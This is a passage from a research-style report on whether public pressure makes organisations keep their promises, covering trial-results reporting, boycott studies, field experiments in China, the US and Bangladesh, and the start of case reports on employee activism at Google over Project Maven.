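European rules require a clinical trial's sponsor, the organisation that runs it, to post results on a public register within a year of the trial's end. Every sponsor had to comply from 21 December 2016. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) covers the whole register, which had 7,274 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of them. Companies had reported 68.1% of theirs, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11.0%.

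The true reporting rate may have been lower. Among trials marked as finished in every country, 29.4% had no end date, so nobody could tell whether their results were overdue. Sponsors had reported results for only about a fifth of these trials.

Goldacre's group also built a website that ranks sponsors and updates every month. By November 2021 sponsors had reported 76.5% of due trials, according to DeVito, in *The EU TrialsTracker*. Figures that the Bennett Institute at Oxford, which runs the site, drew from the register in May 2026 show how unevenly sponsors have improved:

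| Sponsor | Trials due | Reported | Trials with unclear records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis | 1,034 | 100% | 351 |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 737 | 100% | 379 |
| Pfizer | 600 | 98.8% | 242 |
| Charité hospital, Berlin | 185 | 99.5% | 9 |
| University of Oxford | 86 | 100% | 0 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 114 | 27.2% | 76 |
| Hospitals of Paris | 96 | 17.7% | 75 |
| National Cancer Institute, Italy | 63 | 3.2% | 28 |
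| European Institute of Oncology | 41 | 0% | 28 |

GSK signed the AllTrials pledge in 2013 and Novartis did not sign at the time, yet both now have a perfect score, so signing made no visible difference to this measure. It may have affected things the website doesn't count, such as old trials and full study reports.

The ranking probably helped, but it was not the only pressure on sponsors. Eighteen advocacy groups wrote to Europe's medicines regulators asking them to make sponsors comply, and the regulators then acted jointly to improve reporting. The same ranking covers the big British universities, which now report almost everything, and Italian and French hospitals, many of which still report very little. The difference must therefore come from something else, such as how much pressure funders and governments in each country put on them.

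### America's unenforced law

In 2007 Congress required sponsors of many trials to post results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year. A 2016 rule clarified which trials the law covered. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day results are overdue.

The first results under the clearer rule fell due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre) examined 4,209 due trials in September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials and, on time or late, for 63.8%. The share reported on time had not improved since July 2018. Companies did better than universities, and the US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. But companies' overdue trials were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported. This would be expected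 if some companies were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they were.

Medical Xpress (2020) reported the researchers' estimate that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion in fines by then, but the FDA had collected nothing. The group's American website calculates the maximum fine for each late trial at $11,569 a day. At that rate, a trial a year past the end of its notice period could cost its sponsor about $4.2 million. UAEM, a campaign group of students and researchers, counts only five formal notices of noncompliance and no fines in the law's history, so sponsors have had little reason to take that figure seriously.

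UAEM petitioned the FDA to do more. The agency agreed to publish the preliminary warnings it sends to sponsors but refused to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM then used the website's data to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* found that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, so the rise may have had other causes.

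In spring 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers to report trial results. Its own analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that should have had them, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026). Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* cautions that the agency seems to have included some trials with permission to report late. The unreported share in 2019 was 36%.

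### Promise, unenforced law and public naming

| Arrangement | Who checks | Penalty in practice | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free pledges due by 2025 | Campaign groups | Criticism, sometimes a new campaign | 64% |
| Chicken pledges due by 2025 | Campaign groups, with audits required on paper | Criticism | 6% |
| European rule on trial results | Oxford researchers | Public ranking, some pressure from regulators | 76.5% (2021) |
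| American law on trial results | Oxford researchers, the FDA | Public ranking, fines that nobody imposes | About 70% (2026) |

These percentages can't be used to rank the arrangements, because the tasks differ so much. A sponsor with a finished trial only has to write up its results, while a restaurant chain has to pay more for chicken every year.

Europe and America make a fairer comparison because the same researchers launched public rankings in both places in 2018. Public naming alone therefore cannot explain why reporting rose by 27 percentage points in Europe in under four years but by about 7 in America in more than six. The European rule was simpler and covered nearly all drug trials, and regulators followed up. The threat of huge fines did not make American sponsors more diligent, since the FDA never imposed any.

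Penalties seem to work better when they affect something the sponsor needs soon. The US National Institutes of Health, which can withhold research grants, brought 235 researchers into compliance between July and November 2022. Under a British law that took effect on 28 April 2026, the medicines regulator can refuse to approve a sponsor's next trial if the sponsor hasn't reported its results, and can also fine or prosecute the sponsor.

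## Statistical studies of boycotts and NGO campaigns

Economists and sociologists have compared hundreds of campaigns across many industries to see what they achieve, whereas audits start from promises companies have already made. These researchers mostly study boycotts and public protests, because newspapers record them.

### Which boycotts win concessions

The sociologist Brayden King compiled a sample of boycotts of large American companies that five national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. According to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of press coverage, and that coverage made more difference if the company's reputation had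 recently declined.

This fits the half of Johnston's rule that concerns damage, since coverage makes harm to a company more likely and more severe. The cost of conceding is harder to compare because the boycotts were so varied. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, reports that 23% of the boycotts in this period were about religious grievances, 13% about racial discrimination, 11% about the environment and 10% about labour. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advert that showed a black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota pulled the advert and promised to raise its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. Pulling an advert costs much less than changing a supply chain, so the win rate for all boycotts is a poor guide to whether an expensive demand will succeed.

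The estimated effect of press coverage may also partly reflect how serious the accusation was. Newspapers write more about serious charges, and managers might have taken those charges seriously without the coverage. The 37% success rate is also uncertain. King's later sample drew on the same newspapers and years but counted 133 boycotts against 177 firms, and Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) puts that sample's success rate at about 25%.

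### Share prices and admired companies

Boycotts seldom seem to work by reducing sales. King told *Do Boycotts Work?*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue. He and Sarah Soule therefore looked at investors. *Social movements as extra-institutional entrepreneurs* (King and Soule, 2007) used New York Times reports to study protests against American companies from 1962 to 1990. Share prices fell by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and fell further when the story was longer, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $40 million to $100 million in market value.

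BYU News reports that larger protests did no more harm than smaller ones, and boycotts no more than other kinds of protest, although King and Soule had expected both to do more. In King's study of boycotts from 1990 to 2005, formal organisations, street demonstrations and celebrity supporters all brought a boycott more coverage, but none of them made the company's share price fall further when the boycott began. The price fell by about half a percent at the announcement, and by 0.7% on average for each day of national coverage after that.

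These falls in share price show that investors noticed the protests, but they are an imperfect measure of the penalty for refusing the protesters' demands. Investors may sell because they expect the protest to hurt the company, or because they expect the company to give in and pay for what the protesters want. Only the first expectation gives managers a reason to concede. A long article about a protest may also contain damaging facts that would have lowered the price anyway.

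Highly admired companies were an exception. King measured reputation using Fortune magazine's "Most Admired Companies" list, which is based on scores from executives and industry analysts. Shares in the top-ranked companies did not fall at first, but boycotts against them drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts against unranked companies. King advised such companies to concede early, before the coverage builds up.

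McDonnell and King cite earlier research, including their own, which found that large and well-regarded companies are boycotted more often. One explanation is that an accusation against a famous company reaches people who have never heard of the cause. Another is that a good image is easy to contradict. When the Earth Island Institute boycotted Heinz over the dolphins that died in tuna nets, its director said the aim was to attack the company's image as health-conscious and caring. But newspapers also prefer stories about famous companies, so researchers who find boycotts in newspapers will overcount boycotts of these companies.

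### What boycotted companies say about themselves

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested whether companies respond to a boycott by publicising their good works. They searched six newspapers for boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found 221 with full financial data. They then counted the press releases each company issued in the six months before the boycott and the six months after about its charity, environmental programmes, support for schools and similar activities.

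To estimate what the companies would have published anyway, they picked three companies at random for each boycotted one, from among the 500 largest and with the same reputation ranking, and kept the one whose earlier output of such releases was most similar. Boycotted companies went from an average of 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the comparison companies fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. After allowing for the comparison group, boycotts raised the number of releases by roughly half. Boycotted companies' other press releases did not increase, so the rise was not part of a general increase in publicity.

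The average hides large differences between companies. McDonnell and King use two terms for what they found:

- **Threat amplification** means that heavier coverage makes a company do more of what it already does. If a company had published nothing about its good works before the boycott, coverage made little difference. If it had published three releases, it was more than twice as likely to publish at least four afterwards under heavy coverage as under light coverage. Such a company already has staff who know how to write these releases, and it may look hypocritical if it goes quiet.
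- **Buffering** means that a company with a high reputation and a long record of such releases responds less than its reputation alone would predict. Among companies with no earlier releases, about 8% of the most admired were likely to publish at least four after the boycott, against under 1% of unranked ones. Among companies with ten earlier releases, the order reversed, with a little over 50% for the most admired and nearly 70% for the unranked. McDonnell and King think that admired companies feel protected by the image they have already built.

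The evidence for buffering is weaker than the evidence for the overall rise. A company that cuts its releases from ten in one half-year to four in the next still counts as having published at least four, so much of the pattern may be habit. Managers were also not asked whether they felt protected.

The effect of coverage also appears only after statistical adjustment. When McDonnell and King controlled for industry, year, company size, the boycott's cause and earlier releases, each additional newspaper article was associated with 12% more releases. Without these controls, the correlation between coverage and later releases was practically zero. The controls are reasonable, but a result that depends on them so heavily could change with a different set.

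Even so, this is the closest anyone has come to measuring a public-relations response across many companies. Companies issued press releases more often after a boycott, but the releases were no longer than before and no more likely to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. None of the releases mentioned the boycott. The study doesn't measure whether companies changed the criticised conduct, so a company that gave in and also advertised its good works counts the same as one that only advertised. King's records of concessions cover the same years and mostly the same newspapers, so combining the two datasets would show which companies publicised their good works instead of changing their conduct.

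Some of these defensive gestures may help campaigners later. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. It argues that companies under repeated attack defend themselves by setting up a board committee on social responsibility or publishing a social report, and that these steps later make them more receptive to activists. BP's green advertising had a similar effect when campaigners held the company to its claims. However, social reports became fashionable in those years, and companies may have become more receptive for the same reasons they began publishing the reports.

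### Politicians and directors keep their distance

Boycotts can also weaken a company's ties to politicians. *Blacklisted Benefactors* (McDonnell and Werner, 2015) compared each of 203 companies boycotted between 1990 and 2007 with a company of similar size and reputation in the same industry. American companies give to candidates through political action committees, using money from their managers and shareholders. In the quarter after a boycott, contributions from the boycotted companies' committees fell relative to those from the matched companies' committees, and politicians returned a larger share of the boycotted companies' contributions.

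Refunds are more telling than a drop in donations, because a company may cut its donations for many reasons, including fear that a candidate will publicly refuse the money, but a politician who needs campaign funds seldom returns them. The published version of the study added two measures, according to Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses*. Its abstract reports that boycotted companies received fewer invitations to testify before Congress and won fewer government contracts.

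Many boycotts follow a scandal, which makes their effects hard to isolate. McDonnell and Werner illustrate their argument with Goldman Sachs, whose donations embarrassed politicians after regulators sued it for deceiving investors, and with BP after its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In both examples, politicians had reason to avoid the company even without a boycott. Comparing a boycotted company with a matched company that had no scandal therefore cannot show how much of the effect was due to the campaigners.

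If boycotts do reduce companies' access to politicians, they strengthen the threat of regulation, because a company with less access can be less sure of defeating a bill. Campaigners who want a law as well as a promise from the company may find a boycott worthwhile even if the company never concedes.

*Take a Stand or Keep Your Seat* (McDonnell and Cobb, 2019) found that more board members left companies after boycotts, especially when they shared the activists' politics. Conservative directors were more inclined than liberal ones to stay when the activists had opposing politics. If directors who agree with a boycott resign, the remaining board will be less sympathetic to it, which could work against the campaigners. Data on resignations don't show whether the board then changed its policy.

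### Campaigns and shareholder votes

Votes at a company's annual meeting are easier to measure than reputation, because the company publishes the totals and the date is known in advance. Fioretti and colleagues used these votes in a study of NGO campaigns (revised January 2026). Their data come from Sigwatch, a consulting firm that tracks NGOs for companies, and cover 2,512 campaigns by 731 NGOs against 523 American companies from 2010 to 2021. They matched the campaigns with shareholder proposals on the same subject.

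NGO campaigns against a company are five to six times as common in the week of its annual meeting as in other weeks. NGOs running one of their first three campaigns gained the most from this timing. Searches for their names seemed to rise, newspapers ran more negative stories about the target, and among the American groups with public accounts, the younger ones received more donations. These campaigns came too late to affect that year's votes, but when an experienced NGO campaigned on the day of the meeting, the chance that a shareholder would file a related proposal for the next meeting rose by about 2 percentage points.

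Earlier campaigns had a more direct effect. Fioretti and colleagues count a proposal as successful if it wins a majority or if the shareholder withdraws it before the vote, usually because the company has agreed to do something. Compared with a campaign more than six months before the meeting, a campaign one month before raised the chance of success by 3 percentage points, and one six months before raised it by 2. Among proposals that went to a vote, campaigns one or three months before the meeting raised support by nearly 2 points, from an average of 24%. Campaigns six months before did not change the votes, so they probably helped shareholders reach a settlement.

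An NGO that campaigns a month before a company's shareholder meeting can read the list of proposals first. It may choose subjects that already look likely to do well, which would make its campaign appear more effective than it was. Fioretti and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using the Fashion Transparency Index, a yearly ranking of clothing brands. From 2016 to 2019, its publishers released it on 23 or 24 April to mark the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh, so they did not pick the date to suit any company's meeting. Related proposals were 7 points more likely to succeed if the index came out before the meeting, and won about 8 points more support.

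This is a good idea, but the data cover only 40 proposals at 23 companies. Companies that meet before late April may also differ from those that meet in May or June. The effects are much larger than in the main study, perhaps because a ranking has more influence than an ordinary campaign, or perhaps just because small samples give erratic results.

The study is also one of the few that looked at what companies did later. After campaigns by experienced NGOs three to six months before the meeting, the target's environmental and social scores from MSCI, a firm that rates companies for investors, rose by about 2% over the next year. The average score is around 5 out of 10, so the gain is about a tenth of a point. Campaigns on the day of the meeting had no such effect, and campaigns by newer NGOs well before it may have lowered the scores. A rating can rise because a company has written a better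 policy, so the gain is only weak evidence of better conduct. Similarly, companies that the clothing index ranked two months before their meeting improved their scores by roughly 10 points within a year, but the index gives credit for disclosure as well as for practice.

Sales did not change after campaigns of any kind, which supports King's view that consumers are not the main source of pressure. Ownership mattered more. Fioretti and colleagues report that campaigns worked best at companies where shareholding was neither very concentrated nor very scattered. A single large owner can ignore small shareholders, and thousands of small shareholders are hard to organise. Campaigns therefore help most when investors could act together but need someone to coordinate them.

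### Campaigns that never reached the data

All of these studies have selection bias, because they can only compare campaigns that somebody recorded. In the boycott studies, researchers searched a few national newspapers for the word "boycott", so they would seldom have found local boycotts or boycotts of obscure companies. Of the boycotts that McDonnell and Werner found, 70% appeared in the newspapers only once, on the day of the announcement, so many others probably got no coverage at all.

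Counting these missing boycotts could raise or lower the success rate. Suppose campaigners call 200 boycotts and newspapers report 100 of them, of which 37 succeed, so the reported rate is 37%. If only 10 of the unreported boycotts succeed, the true rate is 47 in 200, or about 24%. If 60 of them succeed because the companies settled before any newspaper covered the boycott, the true rate is 97 in 200, or about 49%.

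McDonnell and King defend leaving unreported boycotts out of their sample by arguing that companies probably ignored them. If so, including them would strengthen the link between media coverage and company response. McDonnell and Werner add that politicians are unlikely to know about unreported boycotts. That is a good reason to leave them out of a study of politicians, but a weaker one for a study of companies, because a company that fears bad publicity has most to gain from settling before a boycott is reported.

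Coverage can also be a result of success. A famous company that gives in makes a better story than one that does nothing, so well-covered boycotts might succeed more often even if coverage had no influence. McDonnell and King reduced this problem by not counting articles about concessions. They also adjusted for how campaigners choose targets, using the number of earlier boycotts against each company and its industry to estimate how likely it was to face one. That adjustment does not correct for how newspapers choose which boycotts to report.

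None of these studies cover private negotiations. Campaigners often talk to a company first and go public only if it refuses, as the animal welfare groups did with Costco. The companies that face boycotts are therefore the ones that refused in private, perhaps because meeting the demand would cost them more. Comparing the success rates of boycotts and negotiations would make negotiation look more effective than it is, because negotiation gets the easy cases. Sigwatch records many campaigns that national newspapers ignore, but only those that an NGO made public.

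The studies also stop watching early:

| Study | Where the campaigns come from | How long it follows the company |
|---|---|---|
| King and Soule | New York Times, 1962–1990 | Days around the protest |
| King (2008) | Five newspapers, 1990–2005 | Until the company concedes or not |
| McDonnell and King | Six newspapers, 1990–2005 | Six months |
| McDonnell and Werner | Six newspapers, 1990–2007 | The following quarter |
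| Fioretti and colleagues | Sigwatch, 2010–2021 | One year |

A cage-free pledge with a deadline ten years away would count as a success in King's study on the day the company made it, as would Nestlé's 1984 promise. To find out whether boycotts with heavy media coverage win promises that last, a researcher would have to check what the 53 companies that conceded did afterwards.

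## Randomised and natural experiments

In the studies of boycotts and shareholder votes, campaigners chose their own targets. Experiments avoid this selection problem because researchers assign the pressure at random. In a natural experiment, an arbitrary rule or an outside event determines who faces pressure, and researchers compare the two groups afterwards.

### Complaints about Chinese factories

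China's largest polluters must run automatic monitors, and the government publishes the hourly readings online. In 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants, which produced more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. More than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019. Local officials could see every morning which plants had broken the limits, but they often did nothing.

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, assigned these plants at random to three groups. From May to December 2020, graduate students checked the readings each day and removed false alarms. Volunteers from three environmental NGOs then complained privately about violations at about five-sevenths of the plants, either to the local environmental bureau or to the plant itself. For another seventh, they posted the complaints on Weibo, a social network similar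 to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. They made no complaints about the remaining seventh. The private and public complaints had nearly the same wording, and the volunteers sent 2,941 in all.

The officials already had the pollution readings, but they could learn from a complaint that somebody minded. If the complaint was public, other people could also see whether the officials acted.

| Group | Violations per 1,000 plants on an average day | Change |
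|---|---|---|
| No complaints | 9.4 | |
| Private complaints | 7.1 | 24% fewer |
| Public complaints | 3.6 | 62% fewer |

Public complaints also cut the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on both measures were too small to distinguish from chance. It made no clear difference whether a private complaint went to the regulator or to the company.

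Visibility seems to explain much of the gap. The researchers paid a marketing firm to add about ten likes and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Officials were 40% more likely to reply to these posts and about 65% more likely to inspect the plant. Officials had told the researchers that their superiors wanted economic growth, but that a protest over pollution could end a career. Plants that made consumer goods responded no more than other plants, so fear of how customers would react is an unlikely explanation.

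Inspectors who visit one plant cannot be at another, so complaints about some plants might let others pollute more. To test this, the researchers put 95% of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that drew no complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints. The air in those cities had 3.5% less sulphur dioxide, although the evidence for that figure is statistically weak.

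The plants could comply cheaply because most large ones already owned the equipment they needed and had been switching it off to save energy. The 62% figure is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to an expensive demand. The effect of the complaints grew over the first months and then levelled off. The volunteers were still complaining when the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the plants switched their equipment off again afterwards.

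### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects fewer than one in a hundred American workplaces a year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. It did not announce the rule. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first was far more likely to appear in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) used this difference to measure how publicity affected other employers nearby.

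He looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations at these neighbours if the original fine was just above the threshold than if it was just below. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations. Without a press release, the average was 2.4, so publicity about one employer cut its neighbours' violations by 73%.

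The improvement lasted at least three years. Over those years, neighbours of employers just above the threshold also had about 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that hospitalised at least three people. Johnson found no effect in other sectors or at made-up thresholds. This is good evidence for Baron and Diermeier's prediction that pressure on one firm can change others, although here a government agency applied the pressure.

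The comparison between publicity and inspections is less certain. In the 2017 draft, one press release deterred as many violations as at least 40 inspections. The published version puts the number at 210, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Both versions give the 73% figure, so the difference comes from how Johnson converted that figure into a number of inspections.

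Employers improved after a press release about a neighbour only in areas with strong unions. Johnson's explanation is that workers use the news to demand safer conditions, and employers have less reason to listen if the workers cannot bargain. Changes in managers' fear of inspection explain the results less well, because neighbours improved at least as much on rules that the press release had not mentioned.

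OSHA could also stop the publicity at any time. After the Trump administration took office in January 2017, the agency's press releases covered safety workshops and industry partnerships, and named no violators for at least the first few months, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. OSHA's *News Releases* show that it was naming violators again by the summer of 2026. Johnson's data end in 2013, so they can't show whether employers complied less once the threat of publicity was gone.

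### Two safety programmes in Bangladesh

The garment trade is a useful case because a legally binding programme and a voluntary one, with much the same aim, ran side by side in Bangladesh for five years.

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories. The bank and shops on the lower floors closed the next day, but the garment workers went in. The building collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Auditors applying an industry code had visited two of the factories shortly before. Campaigners had tried the previous year to get clothing brands to pay for safer buildings, but could not find the four companies they needed to begin.

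Within weeks of the collapse, unions and brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Several American retailers refused to join because it included unions and sent disputes to binding arbitration. In July, a group led by Gap and Walmart launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) compared the two programmes using 69 interviews.

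| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 200 companies, two global union federations, eight Bangladeshi unions | 29 companies, almost all North American |
| Role of unions | Seats on the steering committee | Advice only |
| What companies owed | Funding, and two years of continued buying from Bangladesh | Funding |
| If a company broke its word | Arbitration, enforceable in its home courts | Legal action over unpaid fees only |
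| If a factory punished a worker for raising safety concerns | All member companies had to stop buying from it | Each company decided for itself |

The voluntary programme was strict with factories. By September 2016 the Alliance had suspended 97 of them and the Accord had cut off 41, although the Alliance covered only 600 to 700 factories. A factory could lose its customers under either programme. The main difference was in the brands' obligations, as only the Accord let unions take a brand to arbitration.

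*Creating Representation through Industrial Democracy versus CSR* (Reinecke and Donaghey, 2023) describes the Accord and the Alliance as a natural experiment. They are one only in a loose sense, because brands chose which programme to join and the programmes influenced each other. The two agreed on common building standards and accepted each other's inspections. Under pressure from comparisons with the Accord, the Alliance set up a labour committee and later added a rule against punishing workers. Comparing the two therefore probably understates what the Accord achieved, since the Alliance would have been weaker without it.

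The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. The Accord's Bangladeshi office passed its work to a local council in June 2020. According to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*, the brands' duties under the agreement ran out in August 2021, and unions had to push for a binding successor. The latest version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. A binding commitment can still lapse, but because the expiry date was fixed, campaigners knew when to push for the next one.

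All the evidence on building repairs comes from before-and-after comparisons. IndustriALL, one of the union federations that signed the Accord, reports more than 48,000 factory inspections and the completion of 81% of required repairs. Deaths in the industry fell from about 71 a year to 17, according to NYU Stern's *Research on worker safety at factories in Bangladesh* (2019). *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits the Accord's binding terms for the repairs, which happened even though buyers were pushing prices down. This is plausible, since factories stood to lose most of their foreign customers. But the Alliance, a new labour law and a government repair programme arrived at about the same time. Deaths also vary a lot from year to year, because a single fire or collapse can kill hundreds of people.

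### A randomised trial of safety committees

A randomised trial tested one part of the Alliance's work. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee made up of equal numbers of managers and workers. The committee had to meet and assess the factory's risks every three months. Few factories complied, and the government did little to enforce the requirement.

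*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a trial in which the Alliance's programme to enforce the rule started first in randomly chosen factories. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In 41 of the factories, the Alliance trained committee members for two days, approved a plan of required activities and checked for six months that the committee was carrying it out. A factory that repeatedly failed to send proof risked losing all 29 buyers. The other 43 factories had the same legal duty but stayed under the Alliance's ordinary monitoring, so the trial measured the effect of closer checking, not of the rule itself.

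After about five months, the closely monitored factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on following the committee rule and 0.16 higher on physical safety and awareness. These gains are small. The second would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mostly minor ones, but Boudreau thinks this was because workers had become more willing to report them. Productivity, wages and employment did not fall, which weakens the argument that factories could not afford the committees.

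Boudreau returned nine or ten months after the start, when the intensive checking was over. The factories were still following the committee rule better than the comparison group, but their lead on physical safety had become too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit went to factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

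No worker died at any of the 84 factories during the study, so it cannot show whether committees prevent deaths. All the factories had already elected worker representatives, which often took many months to arrange, and the programme might have done less in factories without them.

Boudreau also cites a 2019 study by Amengual and Distelhorst that compared Gap's supplier factories on either side of an audit's pass mark. Failing the audit led factories to comply better with labour standards if Gap also threatened to reduce their orders. The result supports the deadline test.

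### What happened to workers' pay

Safer factories can still leave workers worse off if the owners pass the cost on to them. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses six rounds of Bangladesh's national labour survey, from 2003 to 2016. It compares the garment industry with a group of other industries, weighted so that their pay and conditions followed the same path as the garment industry's before the Rana Plaza collapse. Any later gap should be due to what happened after the collapse.

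Working conditions for garment workers improved by 0.45 standard deviations, about twice the gain in Boudreau's trial, although the measures differ. Women's wages rose by 20% in 2013 compared with the other industries. The gain had disappeared by 2015, and by 2016 their wages were 20% to 25% lower than they would otherwise have been. Women were also less likely to have a written contract, though the evidence is weaker. Men's wages showed no lasting change.

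A study that ended in 2013 would have found a large gain for women. Bossavie and colleagues suggest that factories paid for better conditions partly by holding down women's wages, since many women had few other job options. Their method cannot separate the effects of the Accord and the Alliance from those of the December 2013 rise in the garment industry's minimum wage or of buyers' decisions to drop small subcontractors, so the study does not establish the effect of either programme.

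Pressure on the same industry in Indonesia seems to have had better results for workers. Campaigns in the 1990s against Nike, Adidas and Reebok led the government to raise minimum wages. According to Boudreau's summary, Harrison and Scorse (2010) found that real wages rose a lot and employment did not fall significantly. This may be because the Indonesian campaigns sought higher pay, while the Bangladeshi programmes sought safer buildings and left pay to the factories.

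### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Protest is easier to study in a survey, because researchers can randomly choose what each person reads. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about different kinds of protest. They supported a movement less if its members blocked roads or damaged property, and in five of the six experiments they also became less sympathetic to its cause. People felt they had less in common with protesters whose behaviour they thought immoral.

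That research was about the group that carried out the protest. Two of the same researchers later tested how a radical group affects support for a more moderate group in the same movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied whether a second group in the movement had extreme goals, or used extreme tactics such as damaging property.

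People supported the moderate group more when the other group used extreme tactics, but not when it only had extreme goals. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison, so people identified with them more. Both sets of findings can be true, since a road blockade may make the blockaders unpopular while increasing support for a charity that wasn't involved.

A real protest gave a similar result. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental charity. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody assigned people at random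 to hear about the protest, and those who followed the news may have changed their minds for other reasons.

All these studies measure public opinion, but a radical group could also help a moderate one by making a company more willing to talk to the moderates, much as ACT UP's protests helped its negotiators with officials. A survey of the public cannot test that, and the managers who decide may react quite differently from people who read a paragraph online. These results are more relevant to a movement that wants a law than to one that wants a company to change, because voters' opinions matter more to legislators than to managers.

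Experiments on AI have mostly tested messages rather than protests against AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This answers the common objection that campaigning on extreme risks distracts from present harms, but the experiments did not measure whether worried people join campaigns or whether companies respond to them.

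### Testing whether promises last

None of these experiments began with a company's promise to campaigners. The Chinese plants and the American employers were already breaking the law, and the law required the Bangladeshi committees. The survey experiments took minutes, and even Boudreau's trial followed its factories for less than a year. Cage-free egg pledges, by contrast, often had deadlines five or ten years away, and the Nestlé agreement took four years to break down.

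Campaigners could run a better test at little cost. More than 1,000 cage-free pledges fell due in 2025, and companies had met only about 36% of them by early 2026. No group can pursue hundreds of companies at once, so some have to wait anyway. If a group randomly chose 200 companies for a renewed campaign and compared them with 200 others, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of pledges kept from 36% to 50%.

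Some of the companies left out might hear about the renewed campaign and act early, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Campaigners could allow for this by copying the Chinese experiment and targeting a larger share of companies in some countries than in others. They would also have to check both groups again several years later, after the campaign had ended, to find out whether the newly kept promises last.

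## Case reports: campaigns aimed at AI companies

Most campaigns against AI companies are less than three years old, so there has been little time to see whether the companies will keep the promises they made. The main exception is Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which its employees won in 2018 and the company withdrew in 2025.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI through Project Maven. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, writes that 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against it in April. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, writes that dozens resigned the next month, though other accounts mention only several. In early June Google said it would not renew the contract, and days later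 it published principles for its AI work.

Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. In October it withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

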